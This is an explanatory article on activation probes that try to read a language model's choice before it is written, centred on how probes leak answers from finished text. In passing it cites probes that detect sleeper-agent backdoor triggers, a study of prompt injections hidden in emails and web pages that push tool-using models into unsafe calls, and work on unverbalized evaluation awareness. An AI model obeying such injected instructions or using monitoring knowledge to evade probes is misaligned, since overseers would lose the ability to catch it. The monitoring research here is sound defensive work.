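# Training and testing activation probes that read a language model's decision before it is written

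## How a language model writes text and what a probe reads

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes numbers from inside a language model and predicts something about the model or its output, such as the part of speech of a word, the truth of a statement, or whether the model is about to refuse a request. Researchers train the probe without changing the language model. The method began in the mid-2010s as a way to study what neural networks had learned about grammar, and is now commonly used to try to predict what a model will do.

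For that later use, timing matters a great deal. A language model writes its text one piece at a time, and a probe can take its numbers from before or after the piece that gives the choice away. If it takes them from after, it may score well through text leakage, which means picking up the answer from words already written. Telling the two cases apart takes some knowledge of how the model writes text.

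### Tokens, layers and the causal mask

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, software uses these probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). The text the user supplies is called the prompt, and the text the model then writes is called the completion.

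Most large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the vector at each token position the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it, so at any depth the vector equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. The vector may hold a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. An activation here means the vector at one token position and one layer. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a six-token text gives 6 × 96 = 576 activations.

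Each layer has two parts. One is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. The other is attention, the only part that moves information between positions. For each position, attention scores the other positions, and a function called softmax turns those scores into weights that add up to one. Attention then uses these weights to mix information from the other positions into that position's vector.

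The causal mask restricts this mixing to the current and earlier positions. It adds minus infinity to the score of every later position before the softmax, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. The softmax exponentiates the scores, and the exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later positions get no weight. Training requires the mask because, as *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) points out, predicting the next word is trivial for a model that already has the following words.

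The mask also prevents a position from getting information about later tokens indirectly, through another position. Position 4 can draw on position 3, but position 3 has drawn only on positions 1 to 3, and the same holds in every layer. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) expresses this as an equation in which the model's output at position i is a function of tokens 1 to i only.

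### A six-token example

Suppose the model splits the text "Can you help? No." into six tokens. The first four are the prompt, and the model wrote the last two.

| Position | Token at this position | Its activations depend on | Its output predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can | token 1 | token 2 |
| 2 | you | tokens 1–2 | token 3 |
| 3 | help | tokens 1–3 | token 4 |
| 4 | ? | tokens 1–4 | token 5 |
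| 5 | No | tokens 1–5 | token 6 |
| 6 | . | tokens 1–6 | token 7, or the end of the text |

The shift by one is easy to get wrong. The activation at position t produces token t+1. "No" is token 5, but the model computes it at position 4, where the input is a question mark. Only after the software has picked "No" and fed it back does the word enter the computation, as the input at position 5. (The model also computes predictions at positions 1 to 3, but the prompt has already settled what comes next there, so the software throws them away.)

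The decision token is the first written token that reveals the choice the probe should predict, here "No". The generation point is the position whose output is the decision token, here position 4. It is the last position the model computes before the choice appears in the text. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, a study of yes/no questions about cause and effect, Ding and Zhang (2026) place their probe at the generation point, which is the last prompt token. They describe the activation there as the only state from which the model can produce the next token.

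A probe that reads only positions 1 to 4 is a generation-point probe, and one that reads a completion already containing "No" is a finished-text probe. The generation point can also come after the end of the prompt. If the model had written "Well, no", the decision token would be the seventh token, the generation point would be the comma at position 6, and a generation-point probe could also read "Well".

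### Greedy decoding and sampling

The model's output at position 4 is a set of probabilities, and a decoding method then picks one token from them. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same completion every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, reduced to a four-word vocabulary, the probabilities for the next word after "So long and thanks for" are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". Greedy decoding picks "all" every time, while sampling picks "the" in about a third of runs.

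A setting called temperature can produce behaviour between the two. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, and values below 1 make the most likely token more likely. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, which is close to greedy.

Each sampled completion is called a rollout. Suppose the model gives "No" a probability of 0.6 and "Yes" 0.4 after "Can you help?", and a researcher samples ten rollouts. Some will begin with "No" and some with "Yes", but the activations at positions 1 to 4 are the same in all ten, because the model computes them before the first word of the answer is sampled. A probe on those positions therefore can't distinguish the rollouts from this prompt, and at best can recover the 0.6 probability. A probe at position 5 could sort all ten correctly, because the sampled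 word is the input at that position.

### Replay

Most probing work starts from saved text. The researcher collects completions, labels them, and then runs each prompt and completion through the model again to record the activations. This is called replay, or teacher forcing, a term from model training, where the model always gets the true preceding text as input rather than its own guesses.

Replay is fast because all six tokens of the saved text already exist, so the model can process them in parallel. A single pass returns the activations of every position at every layer. During writing, the model has to work one token at a time, because token 5 does not exist until the software has picked it.

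Running the model over the saved text gives the same activations as during writing, apart from rounding, because the mask still applies. The activation at position 4 still depends only on tokens 1 to 4, so changing the saved completion to "Yes." would not affect the activations at positions 1 to 4. Everyday text generation relies on the same property. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes, software can store what attention needs from past tokens and reuse it at each step, because those values never change as the text grows.

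So a researcher can get valid generation-point activations by replaying the finished text. But the pass also returns the activations at every other position, in one array that doesn't mark where the prompt ends or where the choice falls. Code that takes the last token gets position 6, the full stop, whose activation may well carry information about the "No" before it. Code that averages over the text includes positions 5 and 6 in the average. Even reading one position too late, at the decision token instead of the token before it, is enough to give the probe the answer.

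### The linear probe

The usual probe is linear. It takes an activation h and computes

score = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. With a toy activation h = (2, −1, 0.5), weights w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.3, the score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations and the score measures how far h lies along it.

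Logistic regression, the most common linear probe, converts the score to a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), here about 0.69. To train it, the researcher needs labelled activations, for example 1 where the model went on to decline and 0 where it agreed. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to minimise the average loss, which is −log p for each positive example and −log(1 − p) for each negative one, usually with a penalty on large weights. The activations have thousands of dimensions and there may be only a few hundred examples, so a probe can fit its training set by chance. Its performance is therefore meaningful only on examples not used in training.

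Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a poor way to score a probe when the classes are uneven. If a model declines 5 requests in 100, a probe that always predicts "agrees" is 95% accurate. Many studies instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counted as half. If two refusals score 0.9 and 0.6 and two agreements score 0.7 and 0.2, the refusal scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, which is what the probe that always predicts "agrees" gets. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a probe with a high value still needs a sensible threshold before anyone can use it as an alarm.

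A label often covers a whole text, which has many positions, so many probes use pooling to combine the positions' activations or scores into one. Mean pooling averages either the activations or the scores. For a linear probe, both give the same result, because applying w·h + b to the average activation gives the average of the separate scores. Maximum pooling keeps the highest score, so one position can determine the result. A third method learns weights for the positions during training. In the six-token example, all three methods are harmless over positions 1 to 4, but over positions 1 to 6 they include the written "No" in what the probe reads.

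### What a good score leaves open

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeats this old warning, noting that an activation may hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) recommends treating a successful probe only as a source of hypotheses about what the network does. Showing that the model uses the information takes an intervention such as steering, in which researchers change the activations along a direction and check whether behaviour changes too.

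Ding and Zhang's results show that a probe can often recover an answer from a model's activations when the model writes a different one. They gave eight models 80 questions in which the evidence in the prompt contradicts common sense, for instance a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe at the last prompt token recovered the answer that the evidence supported with an accuracy of at least 0.969 on every model, while the models' own yes/no answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time. The information the probe used was present in the same activation that produced the model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Some of the probe's accuracy may come from wording, since Ding and Zhang concede that their labels partly overlap with the format of the question, and probes trained on one phrasing averaged only 0.672 on others. But the gap between the probe's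 accuracy and the models' is wide enough that the probe probably did recover answers the models failed to give.

For some purposes, it is enough that a probe can decode a signal from the model's activations. Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger sets off. In that work, simple linear probes distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.99. An alarm like this needs a reliable signal, but whether the model itself uses that signal matters less. Claiming that a probe reads the model's decision also requires evidence that the model uses the signal.

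A second, related worry is that the probe may have learned the task by itself. A probe trained to label parts of speech could simply memorise that "walk" is a verb, without using anything the model had computed about the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the first standard remedy in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, kept that tag wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the tags are random, a probe can only succeed by memorising the tag for each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

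Their results, on activations from an earlier language model called ELMo, are a good part of the case for linear probes. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the larger one could have reached that accuracy largely by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised the selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

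*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks on the grounds that giving each word a fixed random tag makes a rather trivial task that does not look like natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when a model with random weights replaced the trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe, so selectivity measures memorising less cleanly than it first appears to.

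A probe for decisions has one label per text, so the usual control shuffles the labels among the examples and trains again. Ding and Zhang's real probes beat the shuffled ones by 0.30 to 0.36 in accuracy. Shuffling takes little compute and is worth doing, but it cannot catch a probe that reads position 5. Such a probe would score close to perfect on the true labels, because "No" is already in the text, and close to chance on shuffled ones, so its selectivity would look excellent.

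## How a probe on finished text reads the answer instead of the decision

A probe that reads position 5 of "Can you help? No." passes the shuffled-label control because it has correctly learned that the model declined in completions that contain "No". A researcher would be wrong to treat the probe's score as evidence of how the model came to decline.

### From the written word to the probe's input

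The residual stream at position 5 starts from the model's vector for "No". *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) shows that anyone who knows the earlier text can identify the word exactly from the activation there. The paper's algorithm recovers the exact text from the activations of a single layer. It works from left to right, trying tokens from the vocabulary at each position until one reproduces the recorded activation, and keeps that token.

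A probe at the decision token has the written choice in its input, so it can read the answer instead of the decision. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) addresses this problem for factual questions. It appends a correct or an incorrect word to a question and compares the activations at that word's position. A difference could mean that the model is rejecting a false statement, or only that the activations represent a different word. The study adds a control with random words to distinguish these two explanations.

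At position 6, an attention head can give nearly all its weight to position 5 and copy the information about the word into the vector for the full stop. Nikolaou and colleagues use the same construction in a proof that two different texts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. Some weights do give different texts the same activation, but random initialisation followed by ordinary training has zero probability of producing them. In billions of comparisons on six models, the researchers found no two texts with the same last-token activation.

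Two activations can differ even if a linear probe can't easily tell them apart. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) read a model's final answer with 0.857 accuracy one token before the model wrote it in its conclusion, but with only 0.389 accuracy two tokens after, where chance was about 0.18. So the copies of the answer at later positions can be weak. But pooling over the completion combines all of them, along with the original unless the researcher has excluded the decision token.

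This becomes leakage because researchers usually label a completion, for example as a refusal, by reading it. The label is then a function of the text, and a probe whose input covers the text only has to approximate that function. It can do this equally well whether the model settled on its answer early, at the last moment or not at all. A deception probe that averages activations over a whole response has the same ambiguity. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives this as a reason to probe the last prompt token, since activations at generated tokens conflate "what the model knows with what it has already committed to saying".

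### A model that tosses a coin

An artificial case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model answers every question with A or B, each with probability 0.5, and then writes 19 more tokens that are the same in either case. A random number in the sampling software picks the answer, so nothing the model computes beforehand can predict it. A generation-point probe gives the A and B rollouts of a prompt the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. Using many different prompts doesn't help, because A and B are equally likely for every prompt. A probe could beat 0.5 only by luck on a small test set.

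Suppose a probe reads the average activation over a finished text of 20 tokens, one of which is the answer, A or B. Along one direction in activation space, the tokens A and B differ by 10, and every token has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging shrinks the difference to 10/20 = 0.5. Independent errors partly cancel, so the noise shrinks too, but only to 1/√20 ≈ 0.22. The classes are then 0.5/0.22 ≈ 2.24 standard deviations apart. For two bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where d is this separation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the AUROC here is Φ(1.58) ≈ 0.94.

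| What the probe reads | Difference between A and B | Noise | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation point | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Decision token | 10 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Mean over 20 tokens | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| Mean over 200 tokens | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Mean over 20 tokens, with a difference of 1 copied to each later token | 1.45 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

If a word changes the activations only at its own position, averaging over a longer completion dilutes the difference, and the AUROC falls to 0.69 at 200 tokens. If attention copies even a tenth of that difference to every later token, the probe becomes almost perfect again, and longer text helps it. In a real model, the noise at neighbouring tokens is correlated, so it averages out less well than it does here, but a trained probe can look for the word in thousands of dimensions.

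In a paper about decisions, 0.94 would look like a strong result. Here the model made no decision for the probe to find.

Real choices are seldom split evenly, but the example extends to uneven ones. Suppose the model writes A with probability 0.9 on half of the prompts and 0.1 on the other half. A generation-point probe that separates the two halves perfectly gets an AUROC of 0.90, the highest it can reach, because sampling sometimes picks the less likely answer. A probe that scores well above 0.90 on these rollouts must be getting part of its score from sampled text. A score of 0.85 alone doesn't show whether the probe used sampled text. Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines the answer, so the maximum rises to 1 and no score can reveal leakage in this way.

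### Comparing rollouts from one prompt

The coin example suggests a direct test. One samples several rollouts from each prompt, keeps the prompts where both outcomes occur, and counts how often the probe scores a positive rollout above a negative one from the same prompt. These rollouts share their activations up to the first token at which they differ, so a probe that separates them must be reading sampled text.

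A generation-point probe on the last prompt token should score exactly 0.5 on this test, with every pair tied. Rounding can make two equal scores differ in a late decimal place, so the comparison needs a small tolerance. Any other result points to a bug, such as reading one position too late. The model's own code can also let later tokens affect earlier positions, a bug that is rarer but harder to notice. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) warns that such a leak causes no crash and improves the scores researchers use to select models. To rule it out, a researcher can run one prompt with two different completions and check that the prompt's activations match.

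*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) uses another check that needs little compute. Before the first layer, an activation reflects only the token at its own position, and the last input token was the same in all of the paper's prompts. A probe trained on that starting vector should be at chance, and theirs scored 0.500. If the researchers had read an answer token by mistake, the probe could have separated the answers even before the first layer.

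A finished-text probe that separates rollouts from one prompt may still be reading something other than the answer. Two rollouts can diverge long before either states a conclusion, and the words in between may hint at that conclusion. Kirin (2026) had to deal with both possibilities in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. Kirin tests whether a probe can use a model's reasoning to predict if its answer to a logic question will be correct. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its stack of layers four times for each token.

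Earlier versions of the study cut each text at the line that begins "FINAL ANSWER" and described the rest as strictly pre-answer. An audit then found that 871 of 1,557 answers (56%) had already stated the correct conclusion in the reasoning before the cut. The mathematics problems had a less obvious fault, because the study cut those texts at the first appearance of the reference number if it came before the answer line. This kept the correct number out of the probe's input, but the label depended on the same number, so the place where the text ended carried information about the label.

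Kirin then restricted the probe to the first 48 generated tokens, and to answers in which a detector found no stated conclusion within those tokens. The probe scored the correct answer above an incorrect answer to the same question in 74% of 73 held-out pairs. The prompt can't explain this, because both answers in a pair share it. The visible words probably explain it, since a TF-IDF classifier, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight, got 75% on the same tokens.

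Much of the probe's signal seems to come from how early an answer states its conclusion. In 185 of the 237 available pairs, the incorrect answer stated its conclusion first. The probe picked the correct answer in 76% of those pairs and in only 52% of the others. It may have picked up signs in the text that the model was rushing to a wrong conclusion. Detecting those signs is useful, but it is different from reading a decision before the model writes it.

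### The activations contain no extra information

Each activation is a function of the preceding text, so anyone with that text and the model's weights can recompute it. Strictly speaking, then, even a good generation-point probe never finds anything in the model that is missing from the text. Nikolaou and colleagues proved the converse, that the activations also determine the text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) builds on that result and studies how to compute the text efficiently from the activations.

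The question is therefore what the model has computed from the text so far. Take the prompt "Is 7,919 a prime number?" The text determines the answer, but a classifier that counts words can't find it. If a linear probe on the last prompt token can find it for numbers absent from the probe's training set, then the model has computed the answer in a form that a simple classifier can read. Villuri and colleagues formalize this with usable information, a 2020 concept that measures how well an observer with limited computing power can predict something. Usable information can grow from layer to layer because processing can make a prediction easier, whereas under the ordinary definition of information, a network's layers can't add anything to their input.

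A text baseline's result therefore depends on which model reads the text. On the 48-token prefixes of the first set of questions that Kirin tested, the probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758. From the same tokens, the word-counting classifier got 0.641, a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model 0.552, and a fine-tuned DeBERTa model 0.770. DeBERTa's result was fragile, falling to 0.523 when the label came from each answer's first stated conclusion instead of its last. Without the DeBERTa baseline, the probe would have seemed clearly better than the text baselines. At the extreme, a text baseline could run a copy of the probed model and match any probe exactly.

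A claim about a decision should therefore name a position and say that the model has computed its choice by that position. This claim could be false at the generation point, but it is trivially true after the decision token because the choice is already in the text.

### Giving the probe only the answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents and a language model answers a question from them. A hallucination in this setting is a statement that the documents do not support. Many researchers have trained probes to detect such statements, often by running already-written good and bad answers through a model. In that case the probed model did not write the answers, so the probe can't be reading its decision to hallucinate. The probe might be reading the model's comparison of the answer with the documents, which would be useful. It might also be recognising bad answers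 by their wording.

In *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, Magata and Shimomura tested whether the probe depends on comparing the answer with the retrieved documents. They replayed each answer under three conditions: alone, with the question, and with both the question and the documents. If the probe depends on the comparison, it should fail when it gets only the answer.

On PHANTOM, a set of financial questions about long documents, a probe with the full input reached an AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) of 0.97. The baseline for AUPRC is the share of positive examples. A probe with only the answer achieved 80.6% of the full-input probe's gain over this baseline. If half of the answers were hallucinated, for example, the baseline would be 0.5 and the answer-only probe would score about 0.88. The full input added a small improvement over the answer alone, and Magata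 and Shimomura describe the result as a mixed regime.

How the bad answers were written matters a great deal. In a stress test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them after seeing the question, the documents and the correct answer, and the answer-only probe did nearly as well as the probe given the full input. The effect was much weaker on TruthfulQA, which has short true and false answers written by people and no retrieved documents. Adding the question there improved results modestly but consistently. Text from a language model told to write a wrong answer may have a recognisable style, but this comparison isn't enough to establish that, because the datasets also differ in length and subject.

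Magata and Shimomura used two controls to test whether a bug in the experimental code produced the signal. One shuffled the labels, and the other, the hash-answer control, presumably replaced each answer with a meaningless code. They conclude from these results that the signal comes from the natural sequence of words in the answers.

The 80.6% measures what a probe can achieve with the answer alone. A probe with the full input may get part of that score differently. For example, if a bad answer both sounds odd and contradicts the documents, either clue is enough to detect it. Removing the documents would then hardly lower the score, even if the full-input probe had relied on the contradiction. The audit does show that a high score on these data is not evidence that the probe compares the answer with the documents.

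Examples that remove the clue from the wording are more informative, and Villuri and colleagues built some. They gave small models a set of premises and a candidate conclusion and trained probes to tell whether the conclusion followed. With the smallest model, a probe had an AUROC of 0.962 on the full input and still had 0.817 without the premises, even though a conclusion can't be judged valid without them. That average combines very different scores for different kinds of false conclusion. When the researchers had negated the true conclusion, the AUROC from the candidate alone was 0.933. When they had swapped the roles in a sentence and kept the same words, it was 0.592, compared with 0.915 from the full input. So on role swaps, the probe depended heavily on what the model had worked out from the premises.

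The same researchers also had models write conclusions, which is closer to the usual study of hallucination. They compared probes with ten simple features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. With labels from two language-model judges and a 4-billion-parameter model, the features scored 0.947 on kinds of problem absent from training, and the probe scored 0.818. The features did well because the models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which a classifier can detect without access to the model. With cruder labels based on keywords, the two were about level, with the probe at 0.856 and the features at 0.870. Villuri and colleagues attribute part of the probe's success there to the labels, which also depended on the surface of the answer.

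Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found the problem in several popular benchmarks. In HaluEval as they used it, the text given to the model includes both a correct and a hallucinated answer. A score based only on word overlap between the answers reached an AUROC of 0.98. Their own probe, DRIFT, reached 0.96 on the same data but 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* argues that the wording of the question can also inflate such scores.

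### A probe on a model that wrote nothing

If the text of a finished answer contains the signal a probe detects, the probe shouldn't need the model that wrote it. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) built a hallucination detector that uses activations from a separate language model, which they call the observer. The observer processes the retrieved documents, the question and the finished response in one pass and generates nothing. They average its activations at a middle layer over the response tokens and compress the average to 512 numbers. A logistic regression then predicts whether human annotators had marked any part of the response as unsupported.

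They trained it on 15,090 responses from RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers by six language models, and tested it on 2,700 others. The AUROC ranged from 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter observer to 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Two of the six models that wrote the answers were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose activations outside researchers cannot access. When they left one model's responses out of the training data, the score on that model's responses changed by at most about 0.02.

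Their comparison of reading positions is a real counterpart to the coin example. RAGTruth gives the same documents and question to all six models, so the observer's activation at the last prompt token is the same for all six responses, even when some are faithful and others are not. In this comparison, which used a smaller training set than the main result, a probe at that position scored between 0.522 and 0.524, while a probe on the average activation over the response scored between 0.733 and 0.803. Rathmayr and colleagues leave the documents and the question out of the average because faithful and unfaithful responses share those tokens.

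Response length alone reached an AUROC of 0.664, but their probe detects more than length, since its score fell only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881, when they compared responses of similar length. Other clues in the wording may still contribute to its score. On a different benchmark, HaluEval, the probe scored between 0.837 and 0.943 on question answering but only between 0.643 and 0.704 on summaries, so part of what it learned is specific to its training data. Running the probe on the answers alone would show how much of its score depends on the documents.

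Hussain and Kantarcioglu came to the opposite conclusion about RAGTruth, where nearly all of the 22 detection methods they tried performed close to chance. The most likely reason is their small training set. They used 500 examples and kept a fifth for testing, which left 400 to train a probe with 49,164 input numbers. Rathmayr and colleagues had almost forty times as many examples, but their probe still overfitted badly until they compressed its input or penalised large weights more strongly. *SIRIN* (2026), which presents a hallucination detection toolkit, also reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.88 on the question-answering part of RAGTruth.

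Earlier work had suggested the same conclusion, although Rathmayr and colleagues believed their combination was new. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) trained linear probes on an observer model to find unsupported passages in news summaries. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that probes trained on one model's responses also detect hallucinations in text by other models.

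An observer can learn about the writer's computation only from the words it produced. A probe on the writer's own activations could therefore get a similar score on the same finished text without using anything about how the writer chose its words. The writer's activations may still add something, but Rathmayr and colleagues did not train a probe on them under the same conditions, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

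*Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes a way to measure such an advantage before the answer exists. It divides the information in an activation into a public part, which any model could compute from the question, and a private part, such as whether this particular model succeeded in recalling a fact. Researchers can give the same questions to the answering model and to another model, then train a probe on each model's activations to predict whether the answering model will be correct. The second probe can use only the public part, so only a higher score for the first probe could be evidence of private knowledge.

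## Choosing the decision, the label and the reading position

To test whether a model has computed its choice by some position, a researcher must first define that choice exactly, then find the first token that reveals it, and then move back one position, to the generation point. A researcher who starts from a convenient position instead, such as the last token of the saved text, can easily measure something else.

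### Naming the decision

In tool use, a label for whether a request needs a tool is easily mistaken for a label for the model's decision, which is whether to call one. A tool here is outside software, such as a search engine or a calculator, that a model uses by writing a call in a fixed format. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained probes to predict need and got AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 on six models. The AUROC stayed above 0.9 even where the model failed to act on the need, so in those cases the probe can't have been reading the model's decision. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) also predicts need, and its probes were right on about 75% of steps for GPT-OSS and 71% for Gemma.

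A cleaner design is to train two probes on the same activations, one for whether the model needs a tool and one for whether it calls one. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) does this. Its probe for the call reached a Matthews correlation of at least 0.4 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) over broad ranges of layers and positions, with the clearest signal at the last few tokens and in late layers.

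The negative examples also help define the label. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) studied attacks in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that a tool-using model reads. On the main test model, Qwen2.5-7B, 141 attacks led to an unsafe tool call, 99 did not, and 40 other cases contained no attack. A probe trained to separate the unsafe calls from everything else gave every failed attack a higher score than every clean case, an AUROC of 1.000. But its AUROC for predicting which attacks would succeed was only 0.672, so it had mostly learned to detect attacks.

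When trained only on attacked cases, the same kind of probe reached 0.763 and a logistic regression reached 0.853. A classifier given only the prompt's words reached 0.855, so the right label alone did not make the probe better than classifying the prompt's text. Still, for any decision, the negatives should be cases where the model faced the same situation and chose differently.

### Finding the token that reveals it

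If the model must answer with a single letter, that letter is the decision token and the last prompt token is the generation point. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) probes models at the "=" of an addition problem and trains separate probes for the hundreds, tens and units digits of the sum. The "=" is the generation point for all three digits if the model writes the sum as one token, but only for the hundreds digit if it writes one digit at a time. In the second case, a probe for the tens digit at "=" tests whether the model has computed that digit before it has to write it.

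Models don't always start with the answer, even when told to. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) asked Gemma 4 31B to pick between two routes on a small map and reply only with A or B. In 471 of 4,800 problems, the model's most probable first token was neither letter. Most of these problems contained deliberately misleading rewards, but in 75 ordinary ones the most probable first token was "To". If the model writes a sentence that begins with "To", the letter comes later, so the last prompt token is not the position from which the model generates it.

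Sion avoids the problem by defining the choice as whichever letter has the higher score at the last prompt token. That position is then correct by definition, but the label is a forced choice, and the model might give the other letter if allowed to write its sentence. A researcher who wants the written choice can instead find the letter in each completion and read the activations at the position just before it.

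Searching for the letter can also put the reading position too late. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B is asked whether osteoclasts deposit or resorb bone. The model explains first and writes "Answer: B" at the end. By then it has already written that these cells break down bone and are responsible for "bone reabsorption". Ashok and May treat "reabsorption" as the point where the answer is revealed, but "break down bone" comes several words earlier and is just as clear. Since choosing this point is a matter of judgement, it's safest to read before the earliest candidate. For a large dataset, one can show another language model each completion cut off at various points and find where it starts to guess the answer.

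### What each position lets one claim

| Reading position | What the model has already written | What a good score can show |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token, answer comes first | Nothing | The choice is readable before the model writes it |
| Last prompt token, reasoning comes first | Nothing | The eventual choice is predictable from the prompt, though the model may not have settled it |
| End of private reasoning | All of the reasoning | The choice is readable before the visible reply, perhaps because the reasoning states it |
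| Token before a tool call | Any reasoning and introduction | The model's choice to call a tool is readable before the call |
| Token before an argument of the call | The tool's name and any earlier arguments | The value of that argument is readable, such as who will receive an email |
| Token before an answer that follows filler words | The filler | The choice is readable before the answer, unless the filler gave it away |

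Every claim in the last column also holds only if the prompt's wording alone can't explain the score. None of them shows when the model reached its decision, because, as Sion points out, a reading taken before the output may still come after that point.

In a chat model, the last prompt token usually belongs to the chat template, a fixed text that wraps the user's message and ends by opening the model's turn. The template ends with a newline after the word "assistant" for Qwen2.5, and after the marker that opens the model's reasoning for DeepSeek-R1. These closing tokens are the same for every prompt, so any difference between the activations at the last one must have come from earlier tokens through attention. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice among the last few template tokens as a setting to tune. They all come before the completion,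 so none of them can leak it.

Scores at this position vary widely. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.889 to 0.983 for predicting the later behaviour of four models, on prompts with content held out of training. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), probes best predicted whether a model would write a particular marker from the position just before the reasoning, but the best of ten probes had a median AUROC of only 0.661 across four benchmarks.

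Many recent models write private reasoning before their visible reply. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether two such models would call a tool. The probes had AUROCs above 0.90 before the first word of reasoning and close to 1 at the end of the reasoning. The second figure is less surprising, because by then the model has often written that it will call the tool. They also trained a probe at the first token after the reasoning, which they name the decision token. If that token opens a tool call, the probe's input already contains the answer.

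With tool calls, "before the action" can mean before the model writes the call or before the software executes it. A probe that reads between these two points can still help to block a harmful call, but the model's context already contains the call. Sinha found that some early results were too high because the prompts replayed to record activations contained the proposed calls, and removed them. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) deliberately reads the last token of the finished call, which is a sensible position because it aims to judge whether the call is correct.

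A probe at the generation point can still pick up something other than the decision, such as the type of request. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), a probe on Qwen3-8B at the position that predicts the call separated requests to do something from requests to analyse something, with an AUROC above 0.9 by layer 1. The model's preference for the token that starts a call became clear only at layer 27.

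"Generation-point probing" describes such readings but is not an established term. Ding and Zhang refer to the last prompt token, Lugoloobi and colleagues to pre-generation activations, Sinha to pre-action monitoring, and *Detection Without Correction* (2026) to the position-zero signal. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), which probes sentences of reasoning, refers to a causality constraint. These names are not interchangeable, because for a reasoning model "pre-generation" may mean thousands of tokens before the decision token.

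*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) sorts reading positions differently, into fixed positions, positions tied to the signal and combinations of many positions. A generation-point probe can use any of these as long as it reads nothing after the generation point.

### Labels when the model samples

The label for a decision usually comes from running the model and recording what it does. With sampling, a second run may turn out differently. Suppose a model calls a tool in 70% of rollouts from some prompt. A label taken from a single rollout will be "no call" 30% of the time. The 70% rate can be estimated by running many rollouts from the same prompt.

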